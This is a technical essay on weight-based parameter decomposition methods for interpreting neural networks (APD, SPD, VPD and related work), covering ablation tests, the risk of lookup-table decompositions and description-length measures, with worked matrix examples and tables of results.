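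Nobody knows how often real networks behave like this. One reason to doubt that they often do is that a ReLU neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs, so removing a component that feeds the neuron shifts the threshold for everything else that uses that neuron. In support of the idea, Braun and colleagues cite theoretical work by Bushnaq and Mendel on how vectors in parameter space could compute more functions than a network has neurons.

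### The compressed-computation model

The sum requirement succeeds most clearly in easy cases. We can assign each weight to exactly one component in the toy model of superposition and in a small network that Braun and colleagues coded by hand. Heimersheim finds these examples unsatisfying because decomposition is trivial when each neuron serves only one component.

The compressed-computation model seemed to provide stronger evidence. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons to output $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ for every input. A naive solution would give one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. The trained network did better, apparently by sharing neurons between functions. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and these components used much the same neurons as the network. Removing half of the components changed the output only slightly,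 as long as the components for the active inputs were kept. However, some components also included part of a second function.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to a side effect of its design. The model spreads its 100 inputs over 1,000 dimensions along random directions and reads them out again along the same directions. These directions are not quite perpendicular, so each output picks up a little of the other inputs. The neurons therefore have to produce

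$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Nx$$

where $N$ is a matrix of small terms that correct the unwanted mixing. When Bhagat and colleagues set $N$ to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. A network that had learned with the mixing fell back to the naive loss after further training without it. The advantage also grew with the size of $N$, up to a point. They could not fully explain the trained network, hence the "probably" in the title, but Heimersheim, who worked on both papers, no longer regards the model as an example of computation in superposition.

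APD's result is still a valid description of that network. But if the network beats the naive solution only when it has a linear error to correct, the result provides little evidence about whether weights add when a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) provides a better test case. It removes the path that caused the mixing and penalises the fourth power of the error instead of its square. This penalises large errors much more heavily, so the network no longer benefits from ignoring half of the inputs. The resulting network handles all 100 inputs about equally well, with five to seven neurons used for each input and each neuron used for 10 to 12 inputs. The naive solution has about 28 times this network's loss.

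In the simplest version of this network, every weight connects a neuron to a single input or output. We can therefore divide the weights by function, and the parts will sum exactly to the network's weights even though the functions share neurons. It is harder to tell whether each function's weights also work without the others, particularly in the version that spreads the inputs over 1,000 dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test parameter decomposition methods on the network but have not yet reported results.

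### Dropping the requirement in larger models

Cao and colleagues left the sum requirement out of their method, which ties each weight component to a feature in the activations. They had found that the penalties for the sum and for ablations had mixed effects on VPD and generally made their transcoder version worse. Their method did much better than VPD on the language model Qwen-3-8B. Given five text examples, one from a different component, a language model picked out the odd one 57% of the time for their method and 22% for VPD, compared with 20% for guessing.

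This score measures whether the texts that activate a component have something in common. A component could score well without being part of the original matrix, which is what the sum is meant to ensure. Cao and colleagues' editing test is more relevant because they subtracted components from the original weights. When they targeted a single feature in Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they subtracted random components. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9. So a method can apparently find usable pieces of a matrix without accounting for all of it, though we then don't know what the rest does.

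### Fitting the weights without any data

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that uses no examples, so it can't memorise them. The method approximates a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. Each column of $A$ forms a rank-one unit with the matching row of $B$. Each unit reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates, and the units sum to $AB$. All units are active for every input, so there is no causal importance to predict and no L0 to reduce.

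The default version fits the matrix's outputs on a sample of text, but it uses the text only through a single matrix of averages, which makes it hard to store individual examples. The zero-data variant minimises only the squared difference between $W$ and $AB$, so its components can't be made up to fit training examples, though they can still reflect real memorised content if the network's weights contain it.

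Yan and colleagues compared both versions on a matrix from GPT-2 small, limiting the factors to a quarter as many nonzero entries as $W$. The zero-data variant was closer to the weights, with a relative error of 0.366 against 0.415 for the default version. But the default version predicted text better, because it used its limited connections for the directions that activations take. When the sum is only approximate, the decomposition closest to the weights may therefore not best reproduce the network's behaviour.

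An exact sum also doesn't guarantee that the components are the network's real parts. As controls, Yan and colleagues split the same matrix by singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, and by choosing $B$ at random and solving for $A$. Both splits reproduce $W$ perfectly without any data, and nobody would expect the random pieces to be real parts of the network. The sparse units differed from these controls in needing fewer nonzero connections to preserve or destroy the model's performance on a task. Some of that advantage comes from how connections are counted, since every dense unit in this matrix has 3,840 connections, however small its effect.

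Sparse connections also favour units that line up with individual neurons and coordinates, so they could be a poor fit for features spread over many of them. Yan and colleagues accept that their units are not unique and may depend on the objective, the text sample, the starting point and the number of connections allowed. Fitting the weights without data rules out units invented to suit particular examples, but many different sets of units would meet that standard.

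The components are also less certain to add up to the original weights when the method is applied to a whole model. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero entries on more text lowered it to 3.44. This adjustment minimises prediction error but doesn't keep $AB$ near $W$, so anyone who relies on the sum should measure its distance from $W$ again afterwards.

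## Checking every combination of removed components

A lookup table goes wrong only when some of its unneeded components are on and others are off. Only tests that include those settings, such as the any-subset ablation test, can expose it.

### From one ablation to all of them

APD trains only for the joint ablation test, because Braun and colleagues ran the network on its top $k$ components with all the others removed at once.

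SPD gives every subcomponent a mask:

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

Here $g$ is the subcomponent's causal importance on the input, and $r$ is any number from 0 to 1. If the importance is 1, the mask is 1 whatever $r$ is, so the subcomponent always stays. If the importance is 0, the mask equals $r$, which can mean complete removal, no removal or anything in between. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.4 always keeps at least 40% of its size. Multiplying each subcomponent by its mask and adding up the results gives a new set of weights, $W'(r)$. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues require that

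$$f(x\,|\,W'(r)) \approx f(x\,|\,W) \quad \text{for every } r \in [0,1]^C$$

where $C$ is the number of subcomponents and each one has its own $r$. Setting every $r$ to 0 leaves only what the importance values protect, which is the joint ablation test. Setting every $r$ to 1 restores the whole network.

Nobody can try every $r$, so SPD draws the numbers at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. One draw per training step was enough. Because masking every matrix at once gives a noisy training signal, Bushnaq and colleagues also included runs that masked one matrix and left the others intact.

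SPD did better than APD on toy models, though random masks were not the only difference between them. In the toy model of superposition, APD's components had about 89% of their correct length, while SPD's had about 99%. The two methods also gave different results for the output matrix of the compressed-computation model. APD split it into 100 parts, roughly one per function, but SPD found 50 subcomponents that were mostly important together and so formed one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD is right and that APD's value of $k$ was a poor choice. Random masks may also have helped, because the functions share neurons. A part of the output matrix assigned to one function would also respond when another function used the same neurons. Removing only some of the other parts exposes this overlap, which removing all of them at once would hide.

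Random masks can miss harmful combinations when there are many components. With 1,000 unneeded components, the average of the $r$ values is almost always between 0.47 and 0.53, and the chance that all of them fall below 0.1 is $10^{-1000}$. Training therefore never comes close to removing them all at once, or to turning one whole group off while leaving another on. Errors from different components also tend to cancel in a random draw, so the average error can be small even when some combination causes a large error.

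VPD keeps the random masks and adds an adversary, a second optimiser that adjusts the $r$ values to make the output as wrong as possible. At each step of gradient ascent, the adversary moves every $r$ in the direction that increases the error, then clips it to stay between 0 and 1. Training the subcomponents pushes the error back down. To save computation, Bushnaq and colleagues carry the training adversary's $r$ values over from one batch of text to the next and take only three steps per batch. For evaluation, they start a fresh adversary on each batch and run it for more steps, because training might leave the old one stuck at $r$ values from which it can no longer reach the damaging combinations, and its low error would then be meaningless.

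### Components that can only be removed together

Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one makes it wrong. The joint ablation test allows us to call both unimportant, but the any-subset test requires us to call both important.

Our lookup table for the matrix $M$ has such a pair: $\theta_a$ and the leftover, which equals $-\theta_a$. On input $b$, $\theta_a$ outputs $(2,0)$ and the leftover outputs $(-2,0)$. We called both unimportant on $b$, but removing just one of them shifts the output's first coordinate by 2.

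Sometimes the method cuts a single part into two that cancel. Merging them solves the problem, because removing the merged part doesn't change the output. In our case, merging $\theta_a$ with the leftover gives a matrix of zeros, so only the diagonal split remains.

This matters for VPD because it tests rank-one subcomponents separately and only later groups them into larger components. Two subcomponents of the same component may fail the test individually even if the whole component would pass. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice, but they suggest that future methods could form the groups during training.

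### The tests on the two-by-two matrix

Input $a = (1,0)$ shows how much the choice of ablations matters. The correct output is $(2,0)$, which $\theta_a$ gives by itself. The other parts of the lookup table also respond to $a$: $\theta_b$ outputs $(1,2)$, $\theta_c$ outputs $(1,-2)$ and the leftover outputs $(-2,0)$. If we multiply them by $r_b$, $r_c$ and $r_L$, the squared error is

$$(r_b + r_c - 2r_L)^2 + 4(r_b - r_c)^2$$

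Under joint ablation all three numbers are 0, and so is the error. For uniform random masks, each number has a variance of 1/12. The first term then averages 6/12 and the second 8/12, so the average error is 7/6. The worst-case error is 5, which occurs when we keep $\theta_b$ and remove $\theta_c$ and the leftover, so that the output is $(3,2)$. Of the eight ways to switch the three parts fully on or off, the error is zero when all three are off or all three are on, and 4 or 5 in the other six.

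The sensible split has no error under any of these tests. On $a$ it needs only $P_1$, and $P_2$ outputs $(0,0)$ however much of it we keep. On $b$ and $c$ it needs both components, so we remove neither.

We can also keep the lookup table and correct its importance values. In a purely linear network, a component is unimportant only if it outputs zero. On $a$, none of the four parts does. On $b$, only $\theta_c$ does, and on $c$, only $\theta_b$ does. The lookup table therefore needs 4, 3 and 3 parts on the three inputs:

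| Decomposition | Joint error on $a$ | Average error on $a$, random masks | Worst error on $a$ | Mean L0, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | 7/6 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Sensible split | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Diagonal split | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The lookup table has the best L0 under joint ablation but the worst under the any-subset test. The any-subset test is only meaningful alongside L0, because a decomposition that marks every component as important would pass it. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat the adversarial error and L0 as the two most important measures of a decomposition.

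### Combining explanations of single inputs

The any-subset test also tells us whether we can combine what we learn about separate inputs. Suppose that input $x_1$ needs the components in a set $S_1$, and $x_2$ needs those in $S_2$. To describe how the network handles both inputs, we would naturally put the two sets together. On $x_1$, the extra components from $S_2$ are unneeded, so switching them on is one of the combinations that the test allows. If the decomposition passes, we have

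$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2}\theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i \in S_1}\theta_i\Big)$$

and the same holds for $x_2$.

The lookup table does not have this property. It uses $\theta_a$ for $a$ and $\theta_b$ for $b$, and each gives the right output on its own. With both components on, the output is $(3,2)$ on $a$ instead of $(2,0)$, and $(4,4)$ on $b$ instead of $(2,4)$. In the sensible split, $a$ needs $P_1$ and $b needs both components. The two components together make up the whole matrix, so both outputs are correct when the sets are combined.

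Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build up a complete account of a model, starting with single inputs, then narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, then broader ones. If the error on an input stays below some limit for every allowed combination, it stays below that limit however many other sets of components we add. A low average error under random masks doesn't guarantee this, because a union of sets switches each component fully on or fully off, and random masks almost never do.

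It therefore seems worth testing unions directly by running the model on one passage with the components that passage needs plus those that several other passages need. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a similar way to improve their adversary, which could concentrate on sums of the components important elsewhere in the batch. They are unsure whether their current decomposition is robust enough to support combined explanations.

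### Lookup tables that pass

The any-subset requirement stops components from interfering on inputs where they are unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues say this is why it excludes the lookup table, but a component can be made up for one example without interfering on any of the others.

The simplest case is a dataset of perpendicular inputs, such as one containing only $b$ and $c$. The diagonal split would be the lookup table for that dataset. Each component would be important on one example and output zero on the other, and the two would sum to $M$ with no leftover.

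The inputs don't even have to be perpendicular. Suppose the dataset contains only $a$ and $b$, and consider

$$\theta_a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \theta_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each component has rank one, gives the correct output on its own input, and outputs $(0,0)$ on the other input. The two components sum to $M$, and the error is zero under every mask. The mean L0 is 1, compared with 1.5 for the sensible split.

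Per-example components can pass the any-subset test if each one reads a direction perpendicular to all of the other inputs. Such directions exist whenever no input is a weighted sum of the others. Adding $c$ violates this condition, because $c = 2a - b$. Any matrix that outputs zero on both $a$ and $b$ must also output zero on $c$, so no component can be necessary for $c$ alone. For a single matrix, the any-subset test therefore rules out per-example components once every input is a weighted sum of other inputs.

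We can apply the same construction to a deep network, one matrix at a time. Every matrix then outputs exactly the original activations whatever the masks are, so no errors accumulate. The smaller matrices in VPD's language model take 768 inputs, so the activations at no more than 768 positions can be linearly independent. A single VPD evaluation batch has far more positions than that. The limit isn't strict for a whole network, because a later nonlinearity can also hide a component's effect. Before trusting a pass on the any-subset test, we should therefore check that the dataset has many more distinct positions than the widest matrix has inputs.

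### What happens with two sentences

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, worked well below that limit. They applied SPD to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Together the sentences had fewer than 20 positions, and each decomposed matrix had 768 subcomponents.

Two sentences use only a small part of the model, which leaves many components free. Christensen and Smith describe a form of cheating in which training could write a new mechanism into these components and drive the importance of everything else to zero. They often saw the last layer keep more active subcomponents than it should, while the other layers became very sparse. They suggest that a few rank-one subcomponents in the last layer could write the right word directly into the output, replacing the steps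 the model uses to reach it. On a large dataset, such subcomponents would cause errors on all the other examples.

They fixed this by masking a random selection of layers and using the original weights in the rest. A made-up mechanism then can't depend on the other layers being absent, and it may clash with them when they are present. VPD similarly masks a random number of the 24 weight matrices at each position.

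With this change, Christensen and Smith found 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences. In the first layer's MLP, two responded only to parts of Bryant's name and one only to "Woods". When they removed the corresponding directions from the original weights, the model became much less likely to name the right sport, and unrelated facts were largely unaffected. This is better evidence than a low error in the decomposed model, because they made the change in the original model. It still doesn't prove that the model stores the fact in that layer, since, as they point out, researchers can edit a fact in places where the network doesn't store it.

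They also decomposed a small two-layer transformer with a known algorithm. Each sequence contains a special token twice, and the model has to output the token that followed the first copy. The first layer passes information about the special token to the token after it, and the second layer uses that information to find the answer. SPD recovered this two-step circuit, with one subcomponent in each of five weight matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

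The output error was only about 0.0001, but the attention pattern in the first layer differed from the original (a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer). Some of this difference probably comes from positions that don't affect the answer, where removing every subcomponent that controls attention makes the attention uniform. Still, these tests compare outputs, so they may miss a change in an intermediate step.

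### How robust the VPD decomposition is

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss of their language model under several kinds of mask, leaving out the Δ-component in every run except the original. The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute that reaches the same loss:

| What stays in the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
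| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss rises steadily as more subcomponents are removed, as we would expect if the unneeded ones each contribute a little to the output. A lookup table would instead have its highest loss under random masks and recover completely with only the important component left.

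Bushnaq and colleagues say they could get almost perfect losses in the bottom half of the table by training for joint removal, but that this would not mean the decomposition captured more of the model's computation. So when we compare two methods by joint removal, we need to know whether either was trained on it. Christensen and Smith, for example, included it in their training loss because random masks gave a noisier signal.

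The adversary produced much larger errors. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it on a batch of 128 passages and measured the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the ablated model, where 0 means that the predictions are identical:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, the divergence under random masks is about 0.24. After 20 steps the model can still write text that makes some sense. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 (measured in the usual direction, with natural logarithms). By 160 steps the model does much worse than this uniform guessing, because it gives very low probabilities to tokens to which the original model gives high probabilities.

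Additional steps only give the adversary more time to search the same set of masks, so 0.83 and 40.2 are both lower bounds on the worst error. If we applied the any-subset requirement literally, many subcomponents that VPD classifies as unimportant would count as important, and the average L0 would be higher than 205.

Adversarial training does seem to help. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition without the adversarial loss, keeping everything else the same. The version with the adversarial loss was much better at small values of $r$, where almost nothing of the unneeded subcomponents remains. Random draws rarely reach this region. They also found that an adversary could make the reconstruction worse than random when the decomposition was trained without the adversarial loss. They expect a better adversary could make the decomposition considerably more robust.

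### When the test is too strict

We shouldn't necessarily want a decomposition to pass the test under every possible mask. When a network's circuits are in superposition, the ones an input doesn't use still add a little interference, and an adversarially chosen mask can make these small errors add up to a large one.

Suppose that 10,000 unused circuits each shift an output by 0.001, half upwards and half downwards. The shifts cancel when all the circuits are on. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.03, but an adversary can change it by 5 by removing the 5,000 circuits that push downwards. If the correct output is around 1, the decomposition fails badly, even though it may describe the network's circuits exactly.

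Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalise systematic flaws but not this kind of noise, so in evaluation they make the adversary use the same $r$ values for every passage in the batch. In our example, a mask that lines up 5,000 shifts on one input would not be expected to line them up on another. If the signs on the second input are unrelated, the mask changes its output by only about 0.07.

For the lookup table, however, sharing one mask across inputs does not reduce the worst-case error. Suppose we use the same $r$ values for all three inputs, keeping $\theta_b$ and the leftover and removing $\theta_a$ and $\theta_c$ wherever they are not marked as important. The squared error is 5 on $a$, 4 on $b$ and 4 on $c$. These are the largest possible errors even when each input has its own mask, so one shared mask is enough to show that the leftover interferes with every input.

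Sharing masks also brings the test closer to practical use. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of removing some of a model's knowledge of biology. We would choose one set of components and remove it for all inputs, hoping that the model behaves as before on other subjects. That set is very unlikely to match the noise on a particular sentence about something else. If it did, the damage would be limited to that sentence, whereas a systematic flaw could affect many unrelated inputs.

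The training adversary has more freedom than this, with separate $r$ values for each place in the batch and each position in the text. It keeps these values while the text changes, a compromise to save computation, so it can't tune them closely to one passage. The evaluation adversary has at least one $r$ for each of 38,912 subcomponents, so it could fit some of the noise in a single batch. We could check this by applying the masks from 320 steps to a fresh batch. If the divergence stayed near 40, the flaw would be systematic, but a sharp fall would mean that much of the damage came from noise.

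It is still unclear how much robustness to require. If we require too little, we can't combine explanations of single inputs, but requiring too much leads us to reject short descriptions that are nearly right. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer, but suggest considering which components we might realistically remove and on which inputs we would then use the model. They also concede that unused circuits slightly affect the output, so a description that leaves them out is mostly rather than completely faithful. That seems a reasonable trade-off, but it means that anyone claiming mechanistic faithfulness should specify which masks the decomposition was robust to.

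### Circuits pruned for a single task

Other researchers look for the part of a network that performs one task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes work at OpenAI on language models in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark.

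For each task, they learned a mask to find the fewest nodes that would keep the task loss at 0.15, with every other node frozen at its average value over the training data. A node is a neuron or one of the individual channels through which the model's layers read and write. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections.

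This is a joint ablation test, because Gao and colleagues froze all the other nodes together. When they instead removed the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the tasks dropped severely. Together, the tests show that the circuit can do the task alone and that the rest of the model does it poorly. But neither test covers cases where only some of the other nodes are frozen. Two nodes outside the circuit could have large effects that cancel, and neither test would detect this. Some older methods learn a mask and apply it directly, and Bushnaq and colleagues consider it very unlikely that these masks would survive adversarial ablation.

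The risk here differs somewhat from that of a lookup table, because the nodes already exist in the trained model, so pruning cannot create one to fit an example, and the same mask has to work for every example of a task. But pruning could find a route to the answer that the full model has but does not normally use, or one that other nodes normally modify. Restoring random subsets of the frozen nodes and measuring the loss again would be a way to look for this that takes little compute.

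Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages imperfectly measures faithfulness. They think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

Gao and colleagues' best evidence for one circuit comes from the full model. In the task of closing nested lists, the circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over the preceding text and applies a threshold to decide whether to write one closing bracket or two. If the full model works this way, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should lower the average until it writes only one. They found both errors, and saw the second in the unpruned model, with every node switched on.

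## Counting the length of the whole description

A lookup table fails the any-subset test because its components interfere with one another. We can also object to the table's size, which L0 doesn't measure, because writing down a component for every example takes an enormous amount of space.

Under the minimum description length principle, we prefer the shortest description among those that are accurate enough, measuring length in bits. To describe a network with a decomposition, we first write down the dictionary, meaning the numbers in every component. Then, for each input, we state which components it uses:

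$$\text{total bits} = \text{bits for the dictionary} + \sum_x \text{bits to state what } x \text{ uses}$$

L0 covers only part of the second term. It is the number of components we have to name on an input, but naming each one takes more bits when the dictionary is larger. It takes 3 bits in a dictionary of eight and about 20 in a dictionary of a million. For a sparse autoencoder, we also have to state how active each named component is.

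### One million positions in VPD's language model

Suppose we want to describe VPD's four-layer language model on one million token positions. A lookup table has one component per position, so naming the right one takes $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 20 bits. VPD has 9,972 live subcomponents, of which 205 are active at an average position. To say which 205, we need

$$\log_2\binom{9972}{205} \approx 1{,}440 \text{ bits}$$

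On this half of the count, the lookup table wins by a factor of about 70.

The dictionaries reverse the result. A rank-one piece of an $m \times n$ matrix contains $m+n$ numbers, which is 1,536 for the smallest matrices in the model and 3,840 for the largest. Even if every component in the lookup table were a single piece of the smallest kind, a million of them would contain about 1.5 billion numbers. VPD's live subcomponents contain at most 38 million, and only if all of them belong to the largest matrices. At 16 bits per number, the totals are:

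| Decomposition | Stating what each position uses | Dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.02 billion bits | at least 24.6 billion | at least 24.6 billion |
| VPD | 1.44 billion bits | at most 0.61 billion | at most 2.05 billion |

These figures are calculated from the sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues list, not measured. They understate the size of a working lookup table, because one small piece of one matrix would hardly ever reproduce the model's output. The version that works one matrix at a time needs 24 pieces per position, or about 55 billion numbers in all. However, the two descriptions aren't quite equally accurate, because the lookup table is exact and VPD is approximate.

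The comparison also depends on the amount of data. VPD's dictionary stays the same size as we add positions, while the lookup table needs a new component for each one. The generous version of the lookup table is shorter than VPD's description below about 26,000 positions. The version with 24 pieces is shorter only below about 700 positions, less than two of the model's 512-token passages. So a short total description is good evidence against memorisation on a large dataset, but weak evidence on a handful of prompts.

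VPD doesn't shorten the description of the whole network. The 24 matrices contain about 28 million weights, and the live subcomponents contain somewhere between 15 and 38 million numbers. The saving is on individual inputs, where 205 subcomponents contain at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3% as many as the matrices. This helps someone studying one passage, but a lookup table would save even more.

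### Sparse autoencoders as compression

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the same principle to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. For each input we send the active entries and their values, and we send the decoder once so that the friend can rebuild the activations. If an autoencoder has $D$ dictionary entries and we store each value with $B$ bits, the cost per input is at most about

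$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Lowering L0 without changing the error usually requires a larger dictionary. The first factor then falls while the second rises, and the best autoencoder has an intermediate L0 and dictionary size.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of sending activations from GPT-2 small, with 7 bits per value. An existing autoencoder with 25,000 entries and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly needs 5,376. The third method uses a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, which has an L0 of 1. They report that this needs 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006, with 7 for the value and 1,999 for naming the entry. Multiplying those two numbers instead of adding them gives 13,993. The autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin than the published figure suggests. As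 they point out, the comparison also favors the autoencoder because its reconstruction is approximate, capturing only 93% of the variance.

A real lookup table would have one entry for each position in the dataset, not one for every possible sequence. With a million positions, the formula gives it only 27 bits per token, so the lookup table would be selected by the formula alone. But the formula leaves out the dictionary, which is stored in the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues reason that the decoder has a fixed length, which matters less as the dataset grows. This is true of an ordinary autoencoder but not of a lookup table, whose decoder grows with the dataset. If we include the decoders and spread their length over a million positions, the lookup table needs about 5,400 bits per token and the ordinary autoencoder about 1,540.

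Their experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, avoids this problem by measuring the error on images held out from training. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and values of L0, kept those with about the same test error, and reduced the precision of the active values to roughly 5 bits, which barely changed the error. Then they calculated each autoencoder's description length from how often each entry took each value.

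The narrowest autoencoders had a high L0, and their entries were small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns covering much of the image. The widest had a low L0, and their entries looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an autoencoder between these extremes, whose entries were longer strokes that several digits could share. This is the clearest case of counting bits working as intended, because the autoencoders with the lowest L0 were becoming more like lookup tables and had longer descriptions. But MNIST is a small, simple dataset, and the method requires training many autoencoders before choosing one.

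Minimising description length can also organise concepts differently from minimising L0. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those animals are birds. One dictionary has an entry for birds and another for all other animals. Its L0 is 0.5, and stating whether each entry is active takes 1.62 bits on average. A second dictionary has an entry for animals and another for birds, and we state whether the bird entry is active only when the animal entry is. Its L0 is higher, at 0.75, but the description takes only 1.5 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the second arrangement always has the shorter description, although a penalty on L0 always favours the first.

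They also require that we can understand each active feature separately and add up the results, which they call independent additivity. They don't think brevity is enough, because a compressed file is short but we can't read its bits one at a time. A lookup table meets the additivity requirement trivially, since it has only one active entry to understand.

### The penalty on rank in APD

Braun and colleagues designed APD to minimise the description length of the components used on each data point. Rank is a sensible measure of that length because we can write an $m \times n$ matrix of rank $r$ as $r$ rank-one pieces. This takes about $r(m+n)$ numbers, so halving the rank halves the description.

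But rank is always a whole number, so adding up the ranks gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Braun and colleagues therefore penalise the singular values of each matrix, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions:

$$\sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p, \qquad 0 < p < 1$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ is active on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of the component in layer $l$. A power $p$ below 1 gives a smaller penalty to components concentrated in a few directions. With $p = 1/2$, a matrix with singular values 4 and 0 has a penalty of 2, while one with singular values 2 and 2 has a penalty of 2.83.

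The lookup table for our matrix $M$ scored best when we counted ranks directly, and it still does with the substitute. With $p = 1/2$, the mean penalty is 1.66 for the lookup table, 2.75 for the sensible split and 3.41 for the whole matrix. Both versions ignore inactive components, which make up nearly all of a lookup table's length.

### Circuits that share a rank-one matrix

VPD's subcomponents all have rank one, so a rank penalty can't tell when one of them contains several unrelated circuits. If two circuits write in the same direction $\vec{u}$ but read different directions, their sum is

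$$\vec{u}\,\vec{v}_1^\top + \vec{u}\,\vec{v}_2^\top = \vec{u}\,(\vec{v}_1 + \vec{v}_2)^\top$$

which is again a rank-one matrix.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the problem with a theoretical construction called ping-pong superposition, which packs 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share either the neurons they read from or the neurons they write to, so each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. VPD could therefore return eight subcomponents instead of 64. Every input needs one subcomponent in either case, so L0 doesn't favor separating the circuits, even though each of the eight subcomponents would respond to eight unrelated things.

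VPD's frequency penalty does give a reason. For a batch of $N$ positions, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_x |g_c(x)|^p$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the causal importance of subcomponent $c$ at position $x$. When every importance is either 0 or 1, $s_c$ is simply the number of positions that need the subcomponent. The logarithm makes the penalty grow slightly faster than the number of uses, so a subcomponent that half of the positions need costs more than two that a quarter need.

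Suppose a batch uses each of the 64 circuits 1,000 times. With separate circuits, each position adds $\log_2 1{,}001$, or about 10 bits, to the description. Merging them into eight subcomponents means each subcomponent is used 8,000 times, which raises the length to about 13 bits per position. Separating the circuits therefore saves about three bits per position, because $\log_2 8 = 3$. Bushnaq and colleagues found that too weak a frequency penalty tended to produce fewer subcomponents, which had too many unrelated meanings.

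### Why frequent use should cost more

Bushnaq and colleagues derive the logarithm from the precision with which we have to store each subcomponent. With $b$ bits per number, rounding moves the subcomponent by a distance of about $\delta = a_1 2^{-b}$, where $a_1$ is a constant. They assume that this has no effect at positions where the subcomponent is unimportant. Wherever it is important, it raises the output error by about $a_2\delta^n$, where $a_2$ is another constant and $n$ is a small whole number. If $s_c$ positions need the subcomponent and we allow a total error of $\epsilon$, then

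$$s_c\,a_2\,(a_1 2^{-b})^n < \epsilon$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $b$ gives

$$b > \frac{1}{n}\log_2 s_c + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{a_2}{\epsilon} + \log_2 a_1$$

Only the first term depends on how often we use the subcomponent. If the error grows with the square of the displacement ($n = 2$), a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number. If we count these bits at every use, the total contains a term proportional to $s_c \log_2 s_c$. The penalty adds 1 inside the logarithm for numerical stability.

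The last step of this argument is debatable. We store a subcomponent in the dictionary only once, so we shouldn't have to count its precision again each time a position uses it. Counting it every time makes sense if we describe each input separately to a reader who has no dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues say they settled on this form largely by trial and error, and the derivation is best read as a reason to expect something like a logarithm.

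The penalty also has the side effect of favoring components that only a single input uses, because it is larger for components used on many inputs. For our matrix, $P_1$ is important on three inputs and $P_2$ on two, so the sensible split has a penalty of $(3\log_2 4 + 2\log_2 3)/3 \approx 3.06$. Each per-example component is important on one input, so the lookup table has a penalty of $(3\log_2 2)/3 = 1$.

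| Decomposition | Frequency penalty | Penalty after correcting importance |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1.00 | 6.11 |
| Sensible split | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| Diagonal split | 2.11 | 2.11 |
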